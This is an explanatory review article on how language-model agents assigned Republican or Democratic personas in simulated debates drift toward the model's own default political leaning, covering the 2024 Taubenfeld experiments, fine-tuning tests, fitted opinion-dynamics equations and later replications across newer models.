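# Simulated partisan debaters and their drift toward the language model's own political leaning

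## The 2024 debate experiments and what they observed

Simulated partisan debaters are characters that a large language model (a program trained to continue text) plays in a political argument. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had such characters argue as Republicans and Democrats. During the debates, the characters' stated attitudes moved toward the position the same model takes when it isn't assigned a party. This happened both when the two parties argued with each other and when members of one party talked among themselves.

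### How one model plays several people

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. If the text opens with "John Lin is a pharmacy shopkeeper", an example that Taubenfeld and colleagues borrow from earlier work, the continuation tends to read like the words of a shopkeeper called John. Researchers call such a description a persona and the resulting character an agent. The model that generates the words is the underlying model, and a single underlying model can play every agent in a debate. In a debate between Abigail and Aaron, the software sends the model Abigail's description and the conversation so far, adds the model's reply to the conversation, and then sends the same model Aaron's description and the updated conversation.

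*SAUCE* (Neuberger, Eckhaus and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind the 2024 debates. A few lines in a settings file define each participant: a name, a background story such as "You are very kind and you always try to help others", and the model that writes the replies. When Abigail and Aaron share a model, they therefore differ only in their names and background stories. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares this kind of role-play to improvised theatre. On this account, the model generates a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and the range narrows as the dialogue goes on. The persona, the rest of the conversation and whatever the model absorbed in training would then all influence the next reply.

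Training can give a language model a default leaning, which is the political position it takes on a topic when it has no partisan persona. This leaning differs from model to model. For example, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) uses a 0 to 6 scale on which higher numbers mean more agreement that humans cause climate change. An agent with no assigned side started at 5.91 on average when run on GPT-6 Luna, and at 4.72 when run on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

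Researchers want these agents because real participants are slow and expensive to recruit. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses "substitution thesis" for the idea that agents which can emulate people might also replace them in research. Companies could then try out products on virtual customers, and social scientists could study war or governance with fewer ethical and practical constraints. Using artificial agents to study how people or groups would behave is called social simulation. For such simulations to work, the assigned positions have to persist while the agents interact, as Choudhury argues in a University of Victoria thesis on political debates between agents. But characters are prone to break down over many turns, according to *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

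### Drift and convergence

Much of the argument about simulated debates depends on distinguishing two of the ways a persona can break down, convergence and drift. Convergence means that the agents' attitudes get closer together, whichever way they move, while drift means that attitudes move toward the model's default leaning or in some other consistent direction.

To illustrate the difference between convergence and drift with invented numbers, suppose a Republican agent starts at 2 on a 0 to 10 scale, a Democrat starts at 9, and the model's default leaning is 8. If the two end at 5 and 6, they have converged, but their average is still 5.5, so the pair as a whole has not drifted. If they end at 7 and 8.5, they have converged and drifted, because their average has risen to 7.75. Two Republicans who both start at 2 and end at 5 have drifted without converging, since there was no gap between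 them to close.

Complaints about simulated groups often concern convergence. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, for example, list "premature convergence" among the unnatural things such groups do. A study that records only how far apart the agents are cannot detect drift, and one that records only the average can miss convergence. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, use separate measures. The spread of the agents' scores tracks convergence. For the loss of an assigned stance, they record how far the average agent travels and what share of agents finish on the side where they began. (Their term "alignment drift" covers any departure from the assigned stance under discussion, so it is broader than movement toward the default leaning.)

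### How the debates ran

Taubenfeld and colleagues wanted topics on which real partisans disagree. They took them from Pew Research Center's *Inflation, Health Costs, Partisan Cooperation Among the Nation’s Top Problems*, a survey of 5,115 American adults from June 2023, and chose the four that struck them as most divisive: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. In that survey 64% of Democrats called climate change a very big problem, against 14% of Republicans. Illegal immigration split the parties the other way, with 25% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans calling it a very big problem. (Both groups include people who only lean toward the party.)

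The model wrote the background stories for the characters it played. For the Democrats, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked it for a story about a "passionate Democrat partisan" who believes that climate change, racism and gun violence are big problems but does not believe that illegal immigration is. One story includes the words "you remain unconvinced that illegal immigration is an issue deserving attention". The Republican stories took opposing positions. The model produced 40 stories for each party, with sampling set so that the text varied between stories, and each agent received a different name.

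The researchers wrote the positions into the agents' stories, in wording close to the question they would later ask, so an agent that moves away from such a position is departing from its instructions. With a vague persona, such as "you are a Republican", the model would have to infer the character's view on climate change, and a moderate answer might be a reasonable portrayal of a moderate Republican.

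Some debates also included a Default agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". This instruction specifies a nationality but no party or opinion. Taubenfeld and colleagues assume that the agent's answers reveal the model's default leaning.

A randomly chosen speaker began each debate, and the group then took turns in a fixed order. At each turn, the model received the speaker's background story, the topic and the conversation so far, with a request to complete the next reply in fewer than 50 words. The prompt used the word "debate", but the researchers saw no significant difference when they tried alternatives such as "conversation".

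Every agent gave an attitude score before the first reply and after each full round. On racism, for instance, agents answered "how much do you think that racism is a big problem?" with a number from 0 to 10. The software kept these questions and answers out of the conversation history, so no agent could see its own or another agent's ratings. The researchers turned off random sampling for the ratings, and each agent's background story stayed the same, so little could change an agent's score besides the growing conversation in its prompt.

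Taubenfeld and colleagues ran each experiment 40 times with different pairs of characters and averaged the scores. Their main results come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (the "instruct" version). They also tested two smaller models with downloadable weights, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, both of which ran on a single consumer graphics card. The work first appeared in February 2024, when all three models were current, and was published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The models are now several generations old. Later studies have run similar debates with newer models. One of them, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), also used a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American.

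### Where the attitudes went

In the three-way debates, the Default agent's score stayed roughly the same throughout, while the partisans' scores moved toward it. Most of this movement came in the first round, when each agent had spoken only once. Scores changed so little after the ninth reply that the researchers limited later debates to nine replies to save money.

How much each partisan moved depended on the Default agent's position. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the Default agent was closer to the Democrat, and the Republican moved the most. On illegal immigration, it favoured neither party, and both partisans moved toward the centre.

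The immigration result alone is very weak evidence of drift, because two debaters who simply compromise would also move toward the middle. The other three topics are more informative because the Republican conceded so much more than the Democrat. The Default agent's position offers a reason for that difference, while compromise alone does not. The partisans' average scores also never crossed the Default agent's, and Taubenfeld and colleagues suggest that the default leaning may discourage one party from compromising any further with the other.

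On three of the four topics, the Default agent argued for something close to the Democrat's view, so the Republican faced two opponents and may have shifted because it was outnumbered. To test this, Taubenfeld and colleagues ran the debates again with only the two partisans and compared their scores with the rating the Default agent had given before the original debates. The partisans still moved toward that rating, so the drift did not require the Default agent to take part.

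Taubenfeld and colleagues also ran debates within one party, pairing each of the 40 Republican agents with another Republican. The agents became more moderate, with or without the Default agent present. In human groups, like-minded people are usually expected to strengthen one another's views, which is known as the echo chamber effect. No Democrat took part in these debates, so compromise between the parties cannot explain the change.

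Pairs of Democrats also moved toward the Default agent. This evidence is slightly weaker because the published graphs show Democrat pairs only in debates that included the Default agent, whose arguments may have caused some of the shift.

Characters from both parties who are written to hold strong views are likely to start near one end of the scale, where they have more room to move inward than outward. Noise in the conversation could then push their average toward the middle and look like drift toward the model's leaning. The lopsided movement on three topics suggests that this is not the full explanation. As a stronger check, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model's default leaning by fine-tuning it (training it further) on partisan answers, and the same characters' views shifted with it during debates.

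Mistral and Solar produced broadly the same results as GPT-3.5, except that in Mistral only the partisan further from the Default agent moved, while the nearer one stayed about where it was. This fits drift toward the default leaning quite well and is hard to describe as mutual compromise, since an agent already close to that leaning would have little room to move.

Taubenfeld and colleagues present the debates as graphs, with averages and error bars, and print no table of the partisans' scores. The curves clearly show which way the partisans moved, but the paper doesn't give an exact figure for how many points a typical Republican agent shifted. The only debate score it prints for an unmodified model is the 8.4 out of 10 at which the Default agent on Mistral finished the racism debate. This score gives some idea of how far a default leaning can be from the middle of the scale.

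### Amelia, Andrew and Dominik

A sample debate on climate change shows the drift in the agents' statements. Amelia (a Democrat), Andrew (a Republican) and Dominik (the Default agent) each speak three times.

Amelia opens by calling for immediate action and warning of catastrophe. Andrew answers that he believes in smaller government, that human activity is not the only cause of climate change, and that the proposed remedies would cripple the economy. He would rather deal with illegal immigration. Dominik, who has no party affiliation, then calls the evidence of human impact "overwhelming" and argues that solutions can help both the environment and the economy. His argument is a mild version of Amelia's, and she immediately agrees with him.

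In the second round Andrew is still worried about jobs in the energy sector, but he now wants "a balance" between addressing the issue and protecting the economy. By the third he has "reservations" and is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides". Amelia softens a little too. In her last reply she talks about collaboration and accepts that the economy matters, though she still warns against short-term thinking. Some features of the text are typical of its period, including two replies that stop mid-sentence.

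Taubenfeld and colleagues read this as Andrew taking a less radical stance, which seems fair. He becomes willing to treat climate change as something that needs a solution. But he never withdraws his remark about natural causes, endorses no particular policy, and repeats in his final reply that illegal immigration is the more pressing issue.

The attitude score has the same limitation. It measures how severe an agent thinks a problem is, and a person can think a problem is severe while rejecting every remedy the other party proposes. Pew Research Center asked about the two separately in 2023. Gun violence was among the public's top problems, yet neither party had a significant edge when people said whose gun policy they agreed with. A Republican agent whose climate score rises has moved toward the Democrat on how serious the problem is, but the experiments did not test whether it would then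 accept a carbon tax.

The scores are also self-reports, given by the underlying model answering in character as each agent. Taubenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may not fully match how the agents behave in conversation, and they recommend a systematic evaluation by human readers. As a partial safeguard, they worded the question much as Pew does for real respondents and read many of the debates themselves.

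More recent work suggests that debaters can change their tone without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small groups of newer models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to be friendly, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet in more than 92% of comparisons, they ended on the answer they had started with. Qian's debaters had no partisan personas, so this doesn't contradict the 2024 result, but it does make Andrew's conciliatory tone weak evidence of a changed position. The case for drift in the 2024 debates rests mainly on the scores, which nobody has yet checked against a systematic human reading of what the agents said.

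## Tests of what causes the drift

The 2024 debates alone couldn't show that the default leaning caused the partisan agents' drift, because some other tendency of the model might have raised every agent's score on racism, including the Default agent's. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the default leaning and reran the debates with the same characters. Other researchers have since fitted equations to simulated conversations to estimate how much of each opinion shift comes from the other speaker and how much from the model.

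### Retraining Mistral on partisan answers

Taubenfeld and colleagues used Mistral 7B for this experiment because its weights are freely available. They wrote ten political questions, such as "How do you believe the U.S. should handle immigration and border security?", and had the model produce 90 more in the same style. The neutral wording let them use one list for both parties. The questions also went beyond the four debate topics, to help the model keep its general conversational skills.

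They then gave the model a Republican persona and collected 20 answers to each question, using random sampling so that the answers varied. This produced 2,000 training examples. They trained the model on these examples with next-word prediction, in which it learns to assign a higher probability to each successive word. One pass through the data took less than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card because the training method, QLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights QLoRA adds.

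The researchers used the Default agent's score in the final round of the racism debate to measure how far the default leaning had moved. They also ran two standard tests of general ability: MMLU, which covers knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects, and HellaSwag, which covers common-sense inference.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Default agent's racism score (0–10) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
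|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0 | 83.6 |
| Next-word training, rank 16 | 5.1 | 57.6 | 81.8 |
| Next-word training, rank 64 | 4.3 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Next-word training, rank 128 | 2.5 | 54.3 | 79.7 |
| Next-word training, rank 256 | 1.9 | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Preference training added, rank 8 | 0.4 | 57.0 | 81.4 |

The last row comes from a second stage of training, direct preference optimization. Unlike next-word training, which only gives the model text to imitate, this stage uses pairs of answers, one from the Republican set and one from a matching Democratic set. It adjusts the weights to make the Republican answer more probable relative to the Democratic one. This moved the Default agent almost to the bottom of the scale and lowered the score on each test by only about two points.

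Agents running on the retrained model rated climate change, gun violence and racism as smaller problems than before, and illegal immigration as a bigger one. Training on Democratic answers moved the scores the opposite way or barely changed them. Some scores may have barely changed because they were already high. For example, an agent that already rates racism 8.4 out of 10 can't raise its score much further.

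The debates with retrained models used rank 256, the version that lost about ten points on both tests. A model damaged that much may play any character less faithfully. But general damage wouldn't explain why Republican training lowered the climate scores and raised the immigration scores, so the content of the training examples must have mattered.

### A new destination or a new starting point

The personas stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a model's weights affect the attitudes of the characters it plays. It is less clear whether the experiment also shows that the model's default leaning pulls those characters toward it during a debate. After training on 2,000 Republican answers, the model might play every character as somewhat more Republican from the first rating onward. Scores on climate change would then start and finish lower, with the same amount of drift in between.

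The published graphs plot each debate before and after training. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the effect on the climate change debates as a downward shift of all the lines. Shifting a whole line also moves its starting point, so at least part of the effect probably comes from how the model plays the characters before anyone has spoken. The researchers don't compare the slopes of the lines or state how far each partisan moved between its first and last rating.

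In the original Mistral's debates, only the partisan further from the Default agent moved, which allows a sharper test. On racism, that partisan should be the Republican, because the default is near the top of the scale. After training lowers the default to about 2, the Democrat is further away. If partisans drift toward the default, the Democrat's score should now fall while the Republican's stays roughly the same. If training lowered only the starting points, the Republican's score should still rise. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their result supports a pull toward the default but doesn't separate it from other effects of the training.

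Better evidence that training can change movement comes from a study of how models respond to people who argue with them. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, recorded a model's opinion on a proposition and then exposed it to five turns of argument. They measured how often the model accepted the argument and how often it switched sides, and adjusted for how far apart the two parties had been at the start. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. (A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the state.)

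The researchers then fine-tuned models on the same 52,304 encyclopedia articles, using either the Wikipedia versions or those from Grokipedia, an AI-written rival. The choice of training text could largely erase the political gap in receptiveness, or reverse it. This shows that training can affect which arguments change a model's opinion, as well as the opinion it starts with. It doesn't show a persona drifting toward the model's own leaning, because these models were not playing partisans.

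### Telling compromise from a pull

A small calculation shows how compromise and a pull toward the default leave different traces in the scores. Suppose that in each round an agent's attitude changes by

shift = a(other − own) + b(default − own)

where *a* is the strength of the other speaker's influence and *b* is the strength of the pull toward the default leaning. With invented numbers, let the Republican start at 3, the Democrat at 9 and the default be 8, with *a* = 0.1.

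If *b* is 0, the Republican moves by 0.1 × (9 − 3) = 0.6 and the Democrat by 0.1 × (3 − 9) = −0.6. If *b* is 0.3, the Republican moves by a further 0.3 × (8 − 3) = 1.5 and the Democrat by a further 0.3 × (8 − 9) = −0.3.

| | Start | After one round, b = 0 | After one round, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Democrat | 9 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Gap | 6 | 4.8 | 3 |

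Mutual compromise and the pull toward the default both shrink the gap between the two sides. Compromise doesn't change the mean, because the sides move toward each other by equal amounts. The pull moves the mean toward the default by *b* times the distance between them, here 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

The mean can be used to detect the pull only if the two agents influence each other equally. If *b* is 0, the Republican's *a* is 0.2 and the Democrat's is 0.05, the agents reach 4.2 and 8.7, and the mean rises to 6.45 without any pull toward a default leaning. Unequal influence is a realistic possibility, given what Elbouanani and colleagues found about receptiveness to left-leaning users.

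Two Republicans who both start at 3 have no gap between them, so the first term is zero whatever the value of *a*. With *b* at 0.3, they would both move to 4.5. The Republican pairs in the 2024 experiments are therefore better evidence of a pull toward the model's own leaning than any of the debates between parties.

### Four influences on an opinion

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller version of this equation to simulation data. In each discussion, two agents spent five rounds debating one of twelve statements on subjects from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent began with an assigned opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree). The researchers ran 25 discussions for each combination of topic and starting opinions.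 After every round, they asked both agents for their opinions, without leaving the question in the agents' memory.

Their equation splits the expected shift into four parts:

shift = α(other − own) + β₁(T − own) + β₂(2 − own) + β₃(first − own)

The first part is interaction, the influence of the other agent. The second is topic bias, a pull toward a point *T* specific to the model and topic. The third is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with any statement put to the agent, which pulls it toward +2. The last is anchoring, which applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it toward its partner's initial opinion. Each part fades over the rounds at its own rate.

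Agreement bias and topic bias can look identical if every question is worded in the same direction. Brockers and colleagues therefore asked about each statement and its negation. An agent that holds the view that climate change matters should reject the negated version, while an agent that merely tends to agree will accept both. Taubenfeld and colleagues always asked how big a problem something was, so a habit of agreeing could have raised their agents' scores on racism or climate change. That habit can't explain all their results, because the Republican agents lowered their scores on illegal immigration.

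The fitted strengths differ greatly between models. The numbers below are typical values across the twelve topics. They are coefficients on a rescaled axis, so they can be compared across models and influences but can't be read as points of opinion.

| Model | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
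| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.0008 | −0.007 |

Topic bias is stronger than interaction in the four smaller open models, but weaker in GPT-4o mini and Grok, the two more capable models. Those two changed their opinions least, so the reversal partly reflects how weak their biases are. The estimates are also uncertain, with the 95% ranges for topic bias and interaction overlapping for every model except DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral retrained to undo its safety training.

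A different check gives a firmer ranking. When Brockers and colleagues fitted equations with only one influence at a time, topic bias predicted the shifts best in all six models. Anchoring predicted very little, despite some large coefficients. (The negative sign means that second speakers tended to move away from their partner's opening view.)

Topic bias is close to what Taubenfeld and colleagues mean by a pull toward the default leaning, but Brockers and colleagues estimated *T* from the agents' movements and only afterwards compared it with the answer the model gives without a persona. The two are positively correlated but can differ widely, so a model's answer in isolation is an imperfect guide to where its characters will go. Without a persona, Llama leaned toward agreeing that humans possess free will (0.86), yet its fitted *T* for that statement was −1.99. Llama's strong agreement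 bias pulls in the opposite direction, which makes its *T* hard to interpret on its own.

A pull of this kind also appears in larger groups. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated networks of agents running on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and compared several classic equations for how opinions spread. Adding a pull toward an opinion specific to the model and topic cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. A separate program estimated each agent's opinion from its posts, so this result, unlike the 2024 scores, doesn't depend on self-reports.

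Some simulations seem not to need such a term. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), equations in which agents only average one another's opinions fitted DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 agents closely, and fitted Mistral Large worst. The close fits resemble the *b* = 0 column above. A good fit isn't decisive, however, because averaging with unequal weights can also move a group's mean, as the example with unequal values of *a* showed.

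### Retraining on Telegram messages

Brockers and colleagues also ran their own fine-tuning test, using text written by people instead of a model's own answers. They collected about 30,000 Telegram messages on climate change and had GPT-4o mini sort them by opinion. They then selected 725 messages for each of the five points on the scale and trained a separate version of Mixtral on each set. An agent assigned to "strongly disagree" that climate change is an important issue ran on the version trained on messages expressing that opinion.

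For this test the researchers estimated a separate *T* for each starting opinion. In the original Mixtral, agents told to strongly disagree were drawn toward 1.29, well into agreement. After training, they were drawn toward −0.28. The other changes were smaller. For agents told to disagree, *T* fell from 1.47 to 1.10, so they were still drawn toward agreement.

The equation predicts each shift from the agent's current position, so a lower *T* reflects a change in how agents move, not just in where they start. The 2024 experiment lacked this comparison. However, an agent that kept its opening opinion would also produce a *T* close to that opinion, and Brockers and colleagues trained the models partly to make agents more persistent. The estimated strength of the topic bias rose from 0.20 to 0.39, which suggests that training helped the "strongly disagree" agents by moving the point of attraction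 nearer to their assigned view rather than by weakening the bias. The test covers one model and one topic.

### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Another explanation is that agents move toward what is true. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had ten agents, all played by GPT-3.5 Turbo, exchange tweets about 15 questions with known answers, such as whether the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Each question came in a true and a false version, attributed to a "Theory XYZ". On a scale from −2 to +2, opinions averaged 0 at the start and, by the end, −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones.

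The agents were thus much better at rejecting falsehoods than at accepting truths. If accuracy were the only influence, the two averages should be about equally far from zero. The truth of the claim accounts for roughly 0.9 points, and a tendency to reject whatever Theory XYZ says accounts for roughly 0.4. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model was trained more to refute false statements than to endorse true ones.

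Tests on global warming show how much the wording matters. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that warming is a hoax, the group moved from +2 to −1.3. When all ten began by strongly disagreeing that warming is real, which is nearly the same belief, the group moved only from −2 to −1.2 and still denied it.

Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that agents move toward the model's default leaning whether or not it is accurate. They point to drift on subjective topics and drift toward views that contradict science. The first point is fairly strong, because Republican agents moved toward the model's answer when rating racism as a national problem out of ten, and no scientific finding determines the right rating. Brockers and colleagues found similar drift on another question of values, whether the global distribution of wealth is fair, where Mixtral agents drifted toward −1.81.

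The second point is weaker. The unmodified models already treated climate change as serious, so drift toward an unscientific view could appear only after Republican fine-tuning. The point therefore depends on the same before-and-after graphs, which don't show whether fine-tuning changed where the agents drifted to or only where they started. Agents could also rate climate change as less severe without holding a false belief about the climate. The Telegram test supports the reply better, since it moved the point of attraction away from the scientific consensus for agents assigned to the most sceptical view.

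Chuang and colleagues used only questions with a known answer, which they acknowledge as a limitation. On those questions a well-trained model's default leaning is usually the accurate answer, so drift toward the default and drift toward accuracy predict the same movement. Where the two explanations predict different movement, the evidence favours drift toward the default leaning, though accuracy is one of the things that shapes that leaning.

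Accuracy can also affect a simulation before any persuasion begins. When Brockers and colleagues told Llama to write the thoughts of someone who strongly opposes vaccination, one attempt began with a note that, as a conversational AI, it does not promote such views. The resulting agent rated the need for vaccination at 1.99 instead of the intended −2. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, met a related problem when they set agents to campaign for and against eight claims. After they subtracted the changes that occurred without a campaign, opinion shifts followed the evidence for a claim more closely than the campaigner's assigned side. But some campaigners did not argue for their assigned side, especially when the evidence was against it, so a false claim may have lost support partly because its own advocate argued against it.

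## Whether the drift recurs in other models and set-ups

Researchers have since run simulated debates with newer models, different topics and different ways of scoring attitudes. Republican agents again tended to move toward the Democrats. In a large study of agent communities, however, most of the models moved right, and in some recent models committed partisans stay on their own side throughout.

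### The closest repetition

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru and colleagues ran debates on five models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 7B. They held ten debates per topic, each with opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. They replaced the topic of racism with abortion because their database of debate questions had nothing on racism.

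A separate model, Mistral 7B, replaced the agents' self-ratings. It read each reply and scored from 1 to 7 how strongly the speaker agreed with a statement. The statements concerned particular policies and disputes, such as whether the US should adopt strict gun control, rather than how big a problem gun violence is. A rising score is therefore better evidence about policy views than the 2024 scores were. But Mistral 7B read only one reply at a time, so it could score a polite concession as a change of mind. It is also one of the models whose agents drifted in 2024.

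Democrats and neutral agents mostly stayed near their starting scores, while Republicans moved toward the other two groups' positions. On climate change, the Republican agent run on Llama increasingly agreed that a city should refuse a factory because of the environmental damage. On gun violence, however, it first became more favorable to strict gun control, then reversed and became more strongly opposed.

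Some of the five models give weaker evidence of the drift than others. DeepSeek-R1 played its characters so poorly that all three agents' scores clustered together, which left the Republican agent little room to drift. Gemma's neutral agent sometimes took a more extreme position than the partisans, so it is a doubtful measure of a moderate default. Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen also tended to repeat the same arguments, while attitudes varied more in Llama and GPT-4o mini.

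Some of the Republicans' movement may also come from the closing statements. Bandaru and colleagues measured whether agents returned to their opening view at the end, using the ratio

R = (middle average − closing score) / (middle average − opening score)

A ratio of 1 means a full return to the opening view, 0 means no change from the middle rounds, and a negative ratio means the agent ended even further from where it began. When the software announced the closing statement, Republicans averaged −2.18. At that ratio, a Republican that opened at 2 and averaged 3 in the middle rounds would close at 5.18. Without the announcement, the average was −0.03, and on every topic except climate change Republicans kept moving right instead of moving toward the Democrats late in the debate. The ratio becomes very large when the opening and middle scores are close, so the −2.18 average is not very reliable.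 Still, the announcement may have had an effect simply because an agent asked to sum up writes something conciliatory.

All three agents began further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, this difference had largely disappeared. This fits a drift toward a common position better than it fits agents copying whoever opened the debate.

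Results were mixed in the same-party debates, which used only Llama 3.2. As in 2024, two partisans alone rarely strengthened each other's views. When both were Republicans, one often abandoned its persona and argued the other side. Adding a neutral agent changed this on some topics. Republicans' views hardened on illegal immigration, and Democrats' views hardened on gun violence and abortion.

The gun violence result is compatible with drift, since Llama's neutral agent already favoured gun control. On immigration, the Republicans moved away from the neutral agent, which was much closer to the Democrats, so drift does not fit that result. The neutral agent may have had this effect because Bandaru and colleagues told partisans to try to win it over, so its arrival gave two like-minded debaters someone to persuade.

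### Communities that moved right

The result that conflicts most with a general drift to the left comes from much larger groups. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, placed 32 agents in a network and had them consider a political statement over eight rounds. Each agent's persona came from a real person's survey profile and included details such as age, region, political alignment and personality, but no position on the statement. In every round the agents answered "agree" or "disagree" and sent two-sentence messages to their neighbours. The software labelled each incoming message as coming from a source the agent tended to agree or disagree with.

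The table shows the share of communities whose average opinion was on the right and the share that changed sides between the first and last measurements.

| Model | Right-leaning at start | Right-leaning at end | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
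| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

GPT-4o mini's communities started mostly on the left and still moved right. Bandaru and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as one of the models for their debates, in which Republicans generally moved left. The direction evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model.

When agents can only agree or disagree, a habit of agreeing could look like political drift. El and colleagues guarded against this by using six statements where agreeing is the left-wing answer and six where it is the right-wing answer. If every community came to agree, exactly half would count as right-leaning. A growing habit of agreeing, or of disagreeing, would therefore push a model's share of right-leaning communities toward 50%.

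A habit of favouring one answer label whatever the question would pull a model's political share toward 50%. It can't explain the shifts in Gemma and Qwen, which moved away from 50%, but it could explain GPT-4o mini's rise from 30% to 37%. Llama developed a strong preference for one label across political and mathematical questions, choosing the label coded as positive 16% of the time, down from 39%. That preference could have kept its political share near 50% and hidden a shift in either direction.

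The wording of the statements is harder to rule out as an explanation. Some statements coded as right-wing are claims that many people on the left could accept, such as "Campus speech codes violate First Amendment principles". Some coded as left-wing make sweeping demands, such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". A community that settled on the more moderate-sounding answer would accept the first and reject the second, and would count as moving right both times. But the list also includes a fairly mild left-wing statement, that stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime, so wording may not explain much of the shift. Separate results for each statement would help to settle the question.

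El and colleagues also kept only the statements that produced the most varied answers, because a group that already agrees has nothing to discuss. This probably removed the topics on which the models lean most strongly. They compared each community's later opinions with its starting ones, not with the answers its model gives without a persona. So although the communities drifted in a consistent direction, the results don't show whether they moved toward their model's default leaning or away from it.

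### Committed partisans with and without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested whether simulated partisans lose their positions when nobody argues with them. They created five strong supporters and five strong opponents of government subsidies for electric vehicles. One supporter was a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity, and one opponent headed a taxpayers' union. Over 20 rounds, the agents repeatedly answered six questions, and their answers were scored from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour). Three questions were worded in favour of subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed equally with all six would score 0.

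In the discussion condition, agents wrote statements and read everyone else's. In the control condition, they only answered the questions and could see their own earlier answers.

| Model | Kept side without discussion | Kept side with discussion | Average movement without discussion | Average movement with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
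| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 97% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The 60% figure for Claude Opus 5 makes the change sound larger than it was. Only 20% of its agents crossed to the other side. The remaining 20% presumably finished exactly on the midpoint, which the measure also counts as losing a side.

Agents left alone for 20 rounds all kept their sides, which suggests that personas don't simply fade with time. Claude Opus 5's agents did move by 0.26 on average without discussion, about half as far as with it, so personas may still weaken somewhat on their own.

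Less committed personas were also less stable. One group had a range of milder views and included a rural mechanic sceptical of electric vehicles. The spread of its opinions, measured as a standard deviation, started at 0.47. On Claude Opus 5 it fell to 0.14 without discussion and 0.16 with it, so discussion was hardly needed for convergence. On GPT-4.1 it rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

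Agents can lose their stances without moving left overall, because equal retreats from both sides leave the average unchanged. Some movement went in other directions. GPT-4.1's committed supporters of subsidies became more extreme during discussion, rising from 0.67 to 0.91. With the milder personas, the best-fitting equation for Gemini 3.7 Flash had agents drifting toward −0.29, on the anti-subsidy side.

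### Debating with nobody

Agents in the control condition had no discussion, so they neither read other people's statements nor wrote their own. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading from that of writing. They adapted the 2024 debate procedure for six newer models and had Korean personas discuss environmental and family policy. Each group had six agents, three for each of two positions, who spoke for three rounds and privately chose a position before the debate and after every round.

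On GPT-6 Sol, between 35% and 50% of agents changed position during the debates. The researchers then reran the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own previous replies. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average split as in the debates. Asking the question again without having the agents speak changed 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers but left the groups close to their even starting split. So much of the movement seems to require agents to produce arguments, but not to hear any from others.

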